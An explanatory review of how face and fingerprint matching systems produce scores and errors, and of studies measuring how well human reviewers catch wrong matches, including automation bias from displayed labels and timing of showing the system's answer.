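# Explanations that help human reviewers find and correct wrong biometric matches

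## How an automated match is made and what the reviewer decides

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from characteristics of the body or behaviour, such as the face, fingerprints or iris. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the field's international vocabulary, counts recognition as automated even when a person assists the machine. In many systems, software compares two samples and reports a result, which a person called the reviewer (or "operator" in many sources) then accepts or rejects. The developer is the organisation that builds the software, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a police force or border agency.

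Reviewers matter because the software sometimes matches the wrong person. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that resulted from a mistaken face match. It attributes them to failures of human procedure as well as to the software. The information a system shows besides its result may affect whether a reviewer catches such a mistake. Here, "explanation" means any information from a system about why it reached a result or how far to trust that result.

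### From photograph to score

At an airport gate, for example, the system must compare a traveller's live image with a passport photograph. The camera captures the image and a detector finds the face in it. The software then locates a few landmarks on the face and shifts, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. The crowd-monitoring system *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) uses five landmarks.

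Face recognition software works from a small image. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes a move from inputs of 256 × 256 pixels to tight crops of 112 × 112, or about 12,500 pixels. A reviewer may well see the full photograph, so the person and the software can be judging different images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that organisations keep a high-resolution copy for the reviewer and a low-resolution one for the algorithm.

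Next, a neural network converts the crop into a template (or "embedding"), a fixed-length list of numbers. In the surveillance system *City Sentinel* (2026), the list has 512 entries and takes up about 2 kilobytes. Developers trained the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its parameters to raise the score for two images of one person and lower it for images of two people. They did not specify what it should measure. Kim and colleagues point out that the list blends everything visible in the face, including scars, expression and age, so it is hard to tell afterwards which attribute contributed to a match. Because a reviewer cannot look up an entry for "width of nose", explaining a match requires separate methods.

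The passport photograph has gone through the same steps. The system now has two templates, $x$ and $y$, and computes a similarity score from them, commonly the cosine similarity:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With toy templates of three numbers, $x = (2,1,2)$ and $y = (1,2,2)$ score 8/9, or about 0.89, while $x$ and $z = (2,-2,1)$ score 4/9, or about 0.44.

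Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is higher. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5, so $x$ matches $y$ but not $z$. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35 and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses 0.72, although all three systems build on ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. A score of 0.6 is therefore a match in the first two systems but not in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*. None of these systems' scores is a probability that the two images show the same person.

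### Two errors, one threshold

Two samples from the same person form a mated pair, and two samples from different people a non-mated pair. A system can go wrong on either. A false match is a non-mated pair that it declares a match; a false non-match is a mated pair that it declares different. For a threshold $t$, the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are

$$\text{FMR}(t) = \frac{\text{non-mated pairs scoring above } t}{\text{all non-mated pairs}}, \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = \frac{\text{mated pairs scoring } t \text{ or less}}{\text{all mated pairs}}$$

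"False acceptance" is a common synonym for false match, but it is misleading because a false match can cause the system to reject someone. The trade outlet Biometric Update gives the example of a person who truthfully says they have never registered in a database. If the system falsely matches them to a record, it turns them away.

The scores of mated and non-mated pairs overlap, so no threshold can separate the two groups without errors. A poor photograph lowers a mated pair's score, and a lookalike raises a non-mated pair's score. Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, measured this trade-off for ArcFace on 59,489 mated and two million non-mated pairs of news photographs. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, both are 4.4%. At a stricter threshold that lets through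 only one non-mated pair in 1,000, the system misses 7.8% of mated pairs. The best commercial software does far better on good images. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the leading system in NIST's tests at the end of March 2026 missed about one mated pair in 500 when comparing mugshots, at a threshold that let through one non-mated pair in a million.

Developers and deployers usually set the matching threshold according to the FMR they can tolerate. NIST and FIDO, an industry alliance for sign-in standards, require an FMR of 0.01% or lower, according to *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (2026). To set the threshold, developers and deployers score a large set of non-mated pairs, sort the scores from highest to lowest and count down. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on protecting face templates, describes the rule: with 12,000 non-mated pairs and a target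 of 0.1%, twelve scores may lie above the threshold, so the threshold is the thirteenth highest score. With a target of 0.01%, a single pair would determine the threshold. Supporting a claimed FMR of one in a million therefore requires millions of test comparisons.

It also needs test images and people like those the system will be used on, because the false match rate (FMR) is an average over the sample tested. The Federation of American Scientists cites NIST results from March 2025 in which the top-performing system wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65.

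A deployer who leaves the match cutoff at its default can get more false matches. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition at its default cutoff of 80%, the software matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon answered that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement.

### Why a search always has a top candidate

The airport gate performs verification, which means it compares one sample with one claimed identity. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) quotes the standard definition of verification, the "process of confirming a biometric claim through biometric comparison". Identification starts without a claim, so the system compares one sample, such as a still from a shop camera, with a database of many people. It returns a candidate list, which ranks the highest-scoring entries by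 similarity.

Grother and colleagues illustrate such a list with four invented entries: Pat at 3.142, Bob at 2.998, Ben at 1.602 and Zeke at 0.707. (The scores exceed 1 because not every system uses a cosine.) If the photograph shows Pat but Pat's record is deleted before the search is repeated, Bob ranks first with the same score of 2.998. A reviewer can't tell from the ranking that the right person is missing, because some entry always ranks first. In criminal investigations, the threshold is typically zero and the length of the list is fixed in advance, so the search returns a full list whether or not the person sought is in the database. By NIST's measure, the false positive rate of a search in that mode is 100%.

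With a threshold above zero, a search can return an empty list. Watchlist systems work this way. Most people who pass the camera are not on the list, so the correct result is usually no candidate, and a reviewer steps in only after an alarm. The threshold has to be much stricter than for verification because each search makes as many comparisons as there are records. At an FMR of one in a million, a search of a million strangers' records produces one false match on average. If the comparisons are independent, about 63% of such searches produce at least one. In NIST's test on 26.1 million photographs, limiting false alarms to one search in 400 corresponded to an FMR of roughly one in 10 billion per comparison. The wrong candidates that still pass such a threshold include twins and close lookalikes, who are also hard for a person to tell apart.

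### Fingerprints

Fingerprint systems also use scores, thresholds and error rates, but they usually compare more clearly defined features. The traditional method records minutiae, the points where a skin ridge ends or splits in two, and scores how well their arrangement in one print fits that in the other. Ahmed and Imtiaz tested one openly available minutiae matcher on a small public set of prints, and it missed 13.6% of mated pairs at an FMR of one in 1,000.

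The greater difference is in the human reviewers. People compare faces all their lives, and deployers often assign staff to review face matches without training them. Nobody can read fingerprint ridges without learning how, and Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* that fingerprint reviewers have always needed special training before they could judge a system's result.

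### What the reviewer decides

Grother and colleagues list three conclusions a reviewer can reach: the images show the same person, they show different people, or one of them is too poor to support a decision. Reviewers should have the third option because a low score can come from two different faces or from a bad photograph of the same face. Most experiments and many workflows nevertheless let reviewers only accept or reject the system's result, which gives four outcomes because that result can be right or wrong.

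| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System's result is correct** | The correct result stands | Underreliance: the reviewer introduces an error |
| **System's result is wrong** | Overreliance: the error stands | The reviewer corrects the error |

The table also covers declared non-matches. For example, an attendant at a passport gate mostly deals with people the gate has turned away. If reviewers see only declared matches, they can remove false matches but cannot correct false non-matches, and each correct match they reject becomes another false non-match.

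The share of cases in each cell depends heavily on the setting. If a gate has an FMR of one in 1,000 and one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, a million travellers would include 1,000 impostors, and the gate would wrongly match about one of them. A reviewer who checked every declared match would see close to a million correct matches and about one wrong one. A detective who searches a database that doesn't contain the suspect sees only wrong candidates.

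A plain count of caught errors is a poor measure of a reviewer, since a person who rejects everything catches every false match. Researchers therefore borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the habit of giving one answer. Both start from a pair of rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of mated pairs that the reviewer calls the same person, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-mated pairs that the reviewer calls the same person. Sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) are then

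$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = -\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})}{2}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2. The picture behind the formulas resembles the software's own decision. Each pair gives the reviewer some impression of likeness, mated pairs give a stronger one on average, and the reviewer answers "same" above a private cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread around them; at zero, the reviewer is guessing. The criterion is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards "different", a negative one towards "same".

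If one reviewer calls 84% of mated pairs and 16% of non-mated pairs the same person, $d'$ is about 2 and $c$ is about 0. A second reviewer who says "same" to 50% and 2% of these pairs, respectively, also has a $d'$ of about 2, but a $c$ of about 1. The two are about equally good at telling faces apart, but the second accepts an eighth as many false matches and rejects half of the correct ones. An explanation that improves reviewers' ability to tell faces apart will raise $d'$. If it only makes them more cautious, it will raise $c$, and they will catch more false matches but also reject more correct ones.

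$d'$ cannot be computed from a rate of 0% or 100%, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite at both. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, each reviewer saw only three mated pairs, and anyone who got all three right had a rate of 100%, so the researchers calculated $d'$ from the reviewers' pooled answers. They also had to convert a seven-step certainty scale into two answers, and counted "I am not sure" as "different" in their main analysis.

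### What a system can show the reviewer

Explanations of a match come as numbers, highlighted regions or written reasons. Numbers show the similarity score or a measure of confidence derived from it. The *City Sentinel* dashboard shows one over each face it matches on the live camera feed. Highlighted regions form a saliency map, an overlay that marks which parts of the image raised or lowered the score. *Found in Translation* (2025) uses orange for areas of the face that the system scored as similar and purple for dissimilar ones. Written reasons explain the decision in sentences. In one example from the training data assembled for *VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026), the explanation is that two faces share almond-shaped eyes, a straight nose and a strong jawline, but belong to different people because their eye colour, hair and facial hair differ.

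The similarity score is the number the system compared with its threshold. Explaining that score with a map or a paragraph takes further computation, and the explanation can be wrong about how the system produced the score.

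## Measuring how many wrong matches reviewers catch unaided

Suppose a police force adds saliency maps to its face recognition software and then finds that its reviewers reject 80% of wrong matches. Without an earlier measurement, the force can't tell whether the maps helped, since untrained volunteers have done about as well with no explanation. It also needs to compare how often reviewers rejected correct matches before and after it added the maps, because they may only have become more cautious.

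A baseline also lets a deployer compare explanations with alternatives such as training reviewers, recruiting people who are unusually good at recognising faces, or having several people decide together. Researchers have measured all three. The cleanest baseline is measured with the system's answer hidden, because reviewers who see that answer may be biased towards it.

### Four commercial algorithms and 801 reviewers

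Edakoth and colleagues wanted to test people on the mistakes that current commercial software makes. They ran four commercial algorithms on 2,290 good-quality photographs of 2,087 people, which gave 8,973,535 comparisons across the four. The algorithms were about equally accurate, and each missed at most 1% of mated pairs at every threshold in the study.

Because the algorithms score on different scales, the researchers compared them using the thresholds at which each one gave an FMR of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds divide non-mated pairs into three bands. Pairs in the lowest band count as matches at the one-in-1,000 threshold but not at one in 10,000, and pairs in the highest band count as matches at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million. The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, excluding twins. They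 then added the three lowest-scoring mated pairs above the one-in-a-million threshold, for a total of twelve pairs per algorithm.

Each of the 801 volunteers judged one algorithm's twelve pairs on a tablet. They had no training for the task and no time limit, and they saw no score or decision from the software. Most finished within ten minutes.

| Band | FMR range | Non-mated pairs wrongly accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
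|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10.4% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The reviewers recognised 67% of the mated pairs. That figure and the 8.5% are enough to recompute the first $d'$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.67) - \Phi^{-1}(0.085) = 0.44 - (-1.37) = 1.81$$

The middle band's error rate comes from solving the same formula for the FPR. With a $d'$ of 1.70, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$ is 0.44 − 1.70 = −1.26, so the FPR is 10.4%.

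Untrained people caught more than nine in ten wrong matches in the lower band and about four in five in the higher band. Most of the decline occurred between the middle and higher bands; the confidence intervals for $d'$ in the lower and middle bands overlap.

The 67% is the more worrying result, because reviewers rejected a third of the correct matches even though the software had scored each of them above all the non-mated pairs. A threshold at one in a million would have sorted all twelve pairs correctly, so review could only have added errors. The study design may explain some of this caution, since nine of every twelve pairs showed different people and reviewers may have come to expect that answer.

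### Stricter thresholds leave fewer but harder errors

In 10 million comparisons between photographs of different people, software set to an FMR of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches. At the three stricter thresholds it produces 1,000, 100 and 10. The three bands between the thresholds therefore hold 9,000, 900 and 90 false matches, and the last 10 lie above the range that Edakoth and colleagues tested.

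If reviewers accept 8.5% of the first group, 10.4% of the second and 21% of the third, then 765, 94 and 19 false matches survive review. A deployer's threshold determines which of these groups reach the reviewer at all:

| Threshold set at an FMR of | False matches sent to review | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | 878 | 8.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 113 | 11.4% |
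| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 19 | 21% |

Every row leaves out the 10 untested pairs. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse on such pairs. If reviewers accepted all 10, the last row would become 29 out of 100.

The stricter threshold is still much safer, leaving about 20 errors after review instead of nearly 900, but the software achieves almost all of that reduction. Reviewers remove about 9,100 false matches at the loosest setting and about 70 at the strictest. An agency that sets a strict threshold and counts on human review to catch the remaining false matches is relying on reviewers at the setting where they perform worst.

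These counts are pessimistic because the study used the three hardest pairs in each band. The exaggeration is probably greater in the lower band, which held about 2,000 pairs per algorithm, than in the higher band, which held about 20. If reviewers accept more pairs as scores rise, the true average for the higher band is between 10.4%, the rate at the top of the band below, and 21%, so 9 to 19 of 90 errors would survive review. The share of pairs accepted would still rise with the threshold.

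Other features of the study make reviewers look more accurate than they would be in practice. The photographs were frontal and evenly lit, with neutral expressions, which is rare in stills from shop cameras. Operational databases are also far larger than the study's pool of some 2,000 people, so they contain closer lookalikes.

### Algorithms with similar accuracy

The four algorithms had similar error rates, but some produced errors that were harder for people to catch. In the higher band, $d'$ ranged from 1.06 for the pairs chosen by algorithm C to 1.44 for those chosen by algorithm D. Converting $d'$ back into rates shows that reviewers wrongly accepted about 29% of C's pairs, 24% of B's, and 17% of A's and D's. They recognised mated pairs about equally well for all four algorithms.

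Edakoth and colleagues suggest that overlap between the features an algorithm uses and those a person uses may explain the difference. If both rely on the same features, the same lookalike will fool both. They argue that agencies should consider this overlap when they choose software.

This evidence is too limited to rank products, though. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the band, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the gap, no matter how many people judged it. In the middle band, error rates did not differ significantly, and algorithm A, among the best in the higher band, had the lowest $d'$ of the four. A deployer would have to test its own reviewers on false matches from the product it plans to buy. A standard face-matching test might overestimate their ability. On the updated Glasgow test, whose pairs people helped to select, $d'$ is between 1.64 and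 1.75, compared with 1.24 in the higher band.

### Passport staff and candidate lists

The volunteers in that study were not professionals and compared two faces at a time. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) had already tested professionals on the harder task of checking a candidate list. The Australian Passport Office searches its records for each new applicant's photograph to find people who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers built their test from real passport photographs, using the office's software to pick the eight most similar faces from more than a million. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

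Students and members of the public got 47.6% of the lists right. Passport review staff, who checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, got 48.1%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. Seven specialist examiners who investigate suspected fraud got 69.1%.

Individual scores for passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to years in the job. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to overlook them, but they chose the wrong person about 20 percentage points less often. That skill is useful for catching false matches. It is unclear whether it came from their training, because there were only seven examiners and people who are naturally good at the task may have moved into the specialist role.

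White and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to ageing, since the adults' earlier photographs were nearly ten years old on average. Ageing can't explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant. Those are more likely due to the size of the database, which lets the software find better lookalikes than a researcher could assemble by hand. Participants also did slightly better on non-Caucasian applicants than on Caucasian ones (52.3% against 48.1%), an odd result that fits this explanation, since Australia's passport records may hold fewer non-Caucasian faces from which to draw a convincing lookalike.

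Real fraud is much rarer than in this test. White and colleagues cite one estimate that 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent, and laboratory work in which people checking photo identity cards missed more impostors when impostors were uncommon. Impostors are also rare at airport gates, but three in every four pairs that Edakoth and colleagues tested were non-mated, so the catch rates they measured may be too high for that setting.

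### Trained examiners and super-recognisers

Later studies compared trained examiners with "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave the passport list test to seven super-recognisers, who scored 76%. The groups were small, so their lead over the examiners' 69% could be due to chance.

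The two kinds of expert differed more clearly in how they worked. On another test, super-recognisers did well after seeing a pair for two seconds. Examiners beat students only when they had 30 seconds, which fits their training in comparing faces feature by feature. On a professional proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs, examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on average and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, at 91.0% and 88.0%, against 76.2% for novices. (Accuracy here is the chance that a person rates a random mated pair as more alike than a random non-mated one, so guessing gives 50%.)

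The two groups also made different mistakes. Super-recognisers leaned towards "same person", and many of their errors were false matches that they declared with high confidence. Examiners made no such errors, and they called nearly 10% of pairs inconclusive, while super-recognisers almost never did. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale. A deployer worried about false matches would therefore prefer examiners, provided it can give them enough time to use their expertise, most of which would go unused at a border gate with a queue.

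Group decisions did better than either. In the same proficiency test, 19 forensic laboratories that answered as teams reached 97.4%. Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, found a similar advantage on 20 pairs in which one face wore a mask. Members of the public answered 39.1% of the pairs wrongly, individual examiners 16.4% and professional teams 9.2%. But teams did not get significantly more pairs right than individual examiners. Their error rate was lower partly because they declined to decide on 11.2% of pairs. The comparison with the public also favours the professionals, because the researchers had picked pairs that untrained people failed on, and the professionals had eight weeks and their usual tools.

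The newest evidence on super-recognisers comes from *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026), which analysed the scores of 270 Berlin police officers on three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police images. The wrong candidates in the police tests were an algorithm's false matches, so a good score means avoiding errors that the software makes. The 68 officers who qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests did better on all five police tests, by between 0.42 and 1.34 standard deviations.

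The laboratory tests worked less well for choosing individuals. Some officers who did not qualify as super-recognisers excelled on the police material. The researchers used the police tests to predict who would qualify, with a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The officers were volunteers from a force of nearly 18,000, and Ramon co-developed the police tests and advises the Berlin force. Even so, the result favours selecting reviewers with material from the job.

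Fingerprint examiners accept far fewer wrong matches. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 practising examiners compared fingermarks with prints returned by searches of the FBI's database. They wrongly identified 0.2% of non-mated pairs, and a single participant made most of those errors. No two examiners made the same wrong identification, which suggests that an independent check would catch many of these errors. But they left many pairs undecided, calling 30% of non-mated pairs and a third of mated pairs inconclusive or unusable. They also wrongly excluded 4.2% of mated pairs, and different examiners sometimes made the same wrong exclusion.

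### Morphed passport photographs

A fraudster can also make the passport photograph itself misleading by using a morph, an image that blends two people's faces so that both can travel on the same passport. The software may match either person to the photograph, and the reviewer sees a photograph that does resemble the traveller.

*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Robertson and colleagues, in which 28 volunteers who didn't know about morphs were shown some that blended two faces equally. They judged 68% of these to show the same person as a genuine photograph. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues told their own participants what to look for. They tested 469 professionals, mostly government staff from more than 40 countries, and 103 students. Each participant saw a trusted photograph beside a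 suspect one and decided whether the suspect one was genuine or morphed.

With a trusted photograph for comparison, border guards averaged 64.7%, face comparison experts 72.6% and students 56.9%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. With only the suspect photograph, guards fell to 55.2% and face experts to 64.6%. As in the passport office, specialists scored higher, but scores did not depend on the length of training in face comparison. Even among the face experts, scores with the trusted photograph ranged from 24% to 99.5%.

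Participants did improve with practice during the experiment, from an average accuracy of 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the fourth. They regularly saw their running score, and Godage and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the improvement. Ordinary review work may offer no such feedback, which could be one reason why passport staff improved so little with years of service.

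## Deciding when the reviewer sees the system's answer

Edakoth and colleagues hid the software's decision from their reviewers. At work, reviewers often see the decision before they have compared the faces, and any explanation is shown in addition to it. A reviewer who reads a score or studies a saliency map therefore already knows the system's answer. Experiments have found that showing only the word "same" or "different" beside two faces changes what people decide. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour an automated result over evidence against it.

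A deployer can show the system's answer immediately, show it on request, or withhold it until the reviewer has decided.

### Labels that people try to ignore

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled their task on passport gates. They used 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of them non-mated, since impostors are rare. Each pair had a label beside it that read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%.

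The researchers warned a first group of 30 students that some labels were wrong and asked them to ignore every label, but the labels still affected their judgments. The students judged 81% of mated pairs and 69% of non-mated pairs correctly when the label was right, but only 72% and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy on unresolved pairs was in between.

A second group was told to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong, which is closer to the instructions a real reviewer gets. A third group had the same instructions but more reason to trust the labels. They saw no wrong labels in the first two of three blocks, and in the first block they learned after each answer whether it was right.

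| Group | Fall in accuracy on mated pairs when the label was wrong | Fall on non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Checking the labels | 18 points | 22 points |
| Checking them after two blocks without a wrong label | 25 points | 39 points |

In the second group, accuracy on non-mated pairs dropped from 70% to 48%, so people accepted about half of the impostors wrongly labelled as matches. The third group is the closest to staff at a gate that rarely errs, who see a long run of correct results before the first wrong one. Its 39-point figure is rough, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled non-mated pair. On wrongly labelled pairs overall, the third group did significantly worse than the first, and the second group did not differ significantly from either.

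No group always accepted the label. Even when the label was correct, the second group rejected it for 15% of mated pairs and 30% of non-mated pairs.

### What the label changes

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels may have drawn people's attention away from the faces. If so, labels should reduce reviewers' sensitivity ($d'$), their ability to tell mated from non-mated pairs. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this on 376 volunteers, but later excluded 33 for misjudging pairs of celebrities. Each volunteer rated twelve difficult pairs on a seven-step scale of certainty. One group saw no labels. The others saw labels that were right half the time and supposedly came from a computer or another person.

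| Label | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The confidence intervals for $d'$ overlap, so there is no clear sign that people became worse at telling faces apart, but their criterion for calling two faces the same person shifted. They needed less likeness after a "same" label and more after a "different" label. In the middle of the scale, the shift was a full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". If an explanation appears together with the result, the reviewer's criterion has already shifted by the time they read it.

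Labels shifted volunteers' answers by nearly the same amount whether they were said to come from a person or a computer, even though volunteers were more likely to distrust another person's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). A second reviewer who can see the first one's conclusion is therefore exposed to the same effect. Such information can also sway professionals. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) describes earlier work in which fingerprint examiners who had declared a match tended to change their answer to a non-match or "cannot decide" after hearing that a previous evaluation had matched the prints in error.

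The label influences people more when the images are poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the task with 150 people and covered the lower half of one face in some pairs with a digital mask. The criterion differed between the "different" and "same" labels by 0.21 without masks, almost exactly what Howard and colleagues had found, and by 0.45 with masks. People accepted 33% of masked non-mated pairs labelled "same" and 13% of those labelled "different".

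People also didn't seem to notice that masks made them less accurate. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but their average certainty stayed the same. A second study by Barragan and colleagues found a smaller shift when people had read how accurate the algorithm supposedly was.

Both teams assigned labels without regard to the faces, which helps isolate the effect of a label but makes the wrong labels unlike real errors. Barragan and colleagues point out that modern commercial algorithms would have judged all of their pairs correctly, and they expect real false matches to be much harder for people to catch.

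### Aided reviewers against the system alone

Labels help, probably because they pull people towards the system's answer, which is nearly always right. But people who see labels still make more mistakes than they would by accepting every result.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments in which online volunteers judged 84 face pairs alone and then another 84 with a simulated system's answer on screen. A real network had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers had to add errors to the simulated system's answers. In four experiments, they added the errors to the pairs closest to the network's threshold. In the fifth, they added them to pairs that people found either very easy or very hard. The table gives the results of the three experiments in which volunteers saw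 only "same" or "different" and knew the system's accuracy.

| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Barely better than guessing | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Wrong on pairs easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

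In the other two experiments, the researchers added a similarity score or withheld the system's accuracy, and neither change made a significant difference.

In the first row, the system was wrong on two of 84 pairs, while its users were wrong on about 14. Even if they accepted both of the system's errors, at least 12 of their mistakes must have come from rejecting correct results. Underreliance therefore reduced overall accuracy far more than overreliance did. A deployer mainly worried about false matches might accept this if reviewers caught the system's errors, but they often did not.

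That is clearest in the row with easy errors. Unaided people had judged each pair the system got wrong correctly at least 89% of the time, but people who saw the system's wrong answers were less accurate on those pairs and much less accurate than the system overall. The researchers had expected them to correct the system's mistakes and become more accurate than it. The result for the weak system in the third row is more encouraging. That system was wrong on nearly half the pairs but did not make its users less accurate, even when they did not know how bad it was.

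Trust explains some of the difference between users. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave 160 people a simulated system that was right on 38 of 40 pairs. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the system's 95%. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system gained a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not.

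Only two of the system's 40 results were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would score 95%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a person catches errors, and it doesn't justify hiring trusting reviewers. A few participants reached 100% with the system's help, which required accepting all its correct results and overruling its two mistakes. But three people who had made no errors alone made one, two and three errors with the system, although on different pairs. Participants seem to have known that they would not use the help fully. Carragher and colleagues had told them that the system was 95% accurate, but on average participants predicted that they would score 81.5% with it.

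### Showing the answer after a first judgement

Asking reviewers for a judgement first is one way to keep the label from moving their cutoff. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, did this with 320 people in groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces. In all but the control groups, they saw the machine's suggestion and score after each answer and could then revise that answer. The researchers varied the difficulty of the pairs and corrupted some of the suggestions.

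| Pairs | Accuracy of the machine | First answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Normal | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| Normal | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Hard | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% |

On normal pairs, people mostly kept their own answers when an inaccurate machine disagreed. On hard pairs, a machine that was almost always wrong lowered their accuracy by 16 points, even though they had answered before seeing its suggestion. In a survey afterwards, people with normal pairs rated accurate machines as more useful than inaccurate ones, but people with hard pairs distinguished much less between the two.

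Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested a machine that started at 95% accuracy, fell to 50% and ended at 5%. On normal pairs, its users' accuracy fell from 71% to 67% if they weren't told that the machine had changed, and from 70% to 69% if they were. With 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a gap of a few points is weak evidence. The drop to 38% is stronger evidence. A first judgement gives the reviewer something to compare with the system's answer, but an unsure reviewer may still abandon that judgement.

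### On request, or only on disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the system's answer from the start with two ways of delaying it. Members of the public, recruited online, judged pairs of men's faces. The answers came from FaceNet, an openly available face recognition network, and 92.5% of them were right, with three wrong in every block of 40 pairs.

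In the first experiment, 80 people saw the system's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it on 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice. Overall accuracy was about the same under both arrangements, but results were slightly worse with the key press on pairs where the system was right. When people asked for the answer, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the system's errors but also missed correct answers that would have helped them. People chose which pairs to ask about, so the pairs with and without a request were not equally difficult, and the fair comparison is between the two arrangements overall.

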